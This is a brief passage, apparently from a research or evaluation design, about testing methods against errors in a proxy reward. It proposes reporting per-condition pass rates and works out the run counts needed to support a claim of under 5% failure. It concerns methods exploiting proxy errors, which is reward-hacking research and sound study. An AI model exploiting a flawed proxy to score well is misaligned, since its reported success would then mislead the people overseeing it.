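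The main result would be the proportion of runs that pass in each condition, not the average return. To support a claim that it fails in less than 5% of runs, a method would need to pass 59 out of 59 runs, or 92 out of 93.

More data of the same kind cannot correct errors that favour the proxy, so the condition with those errors needs to be treated separately. A further version could supply a few independently checked scores, to test how many a method needs before it lowers the weight again.
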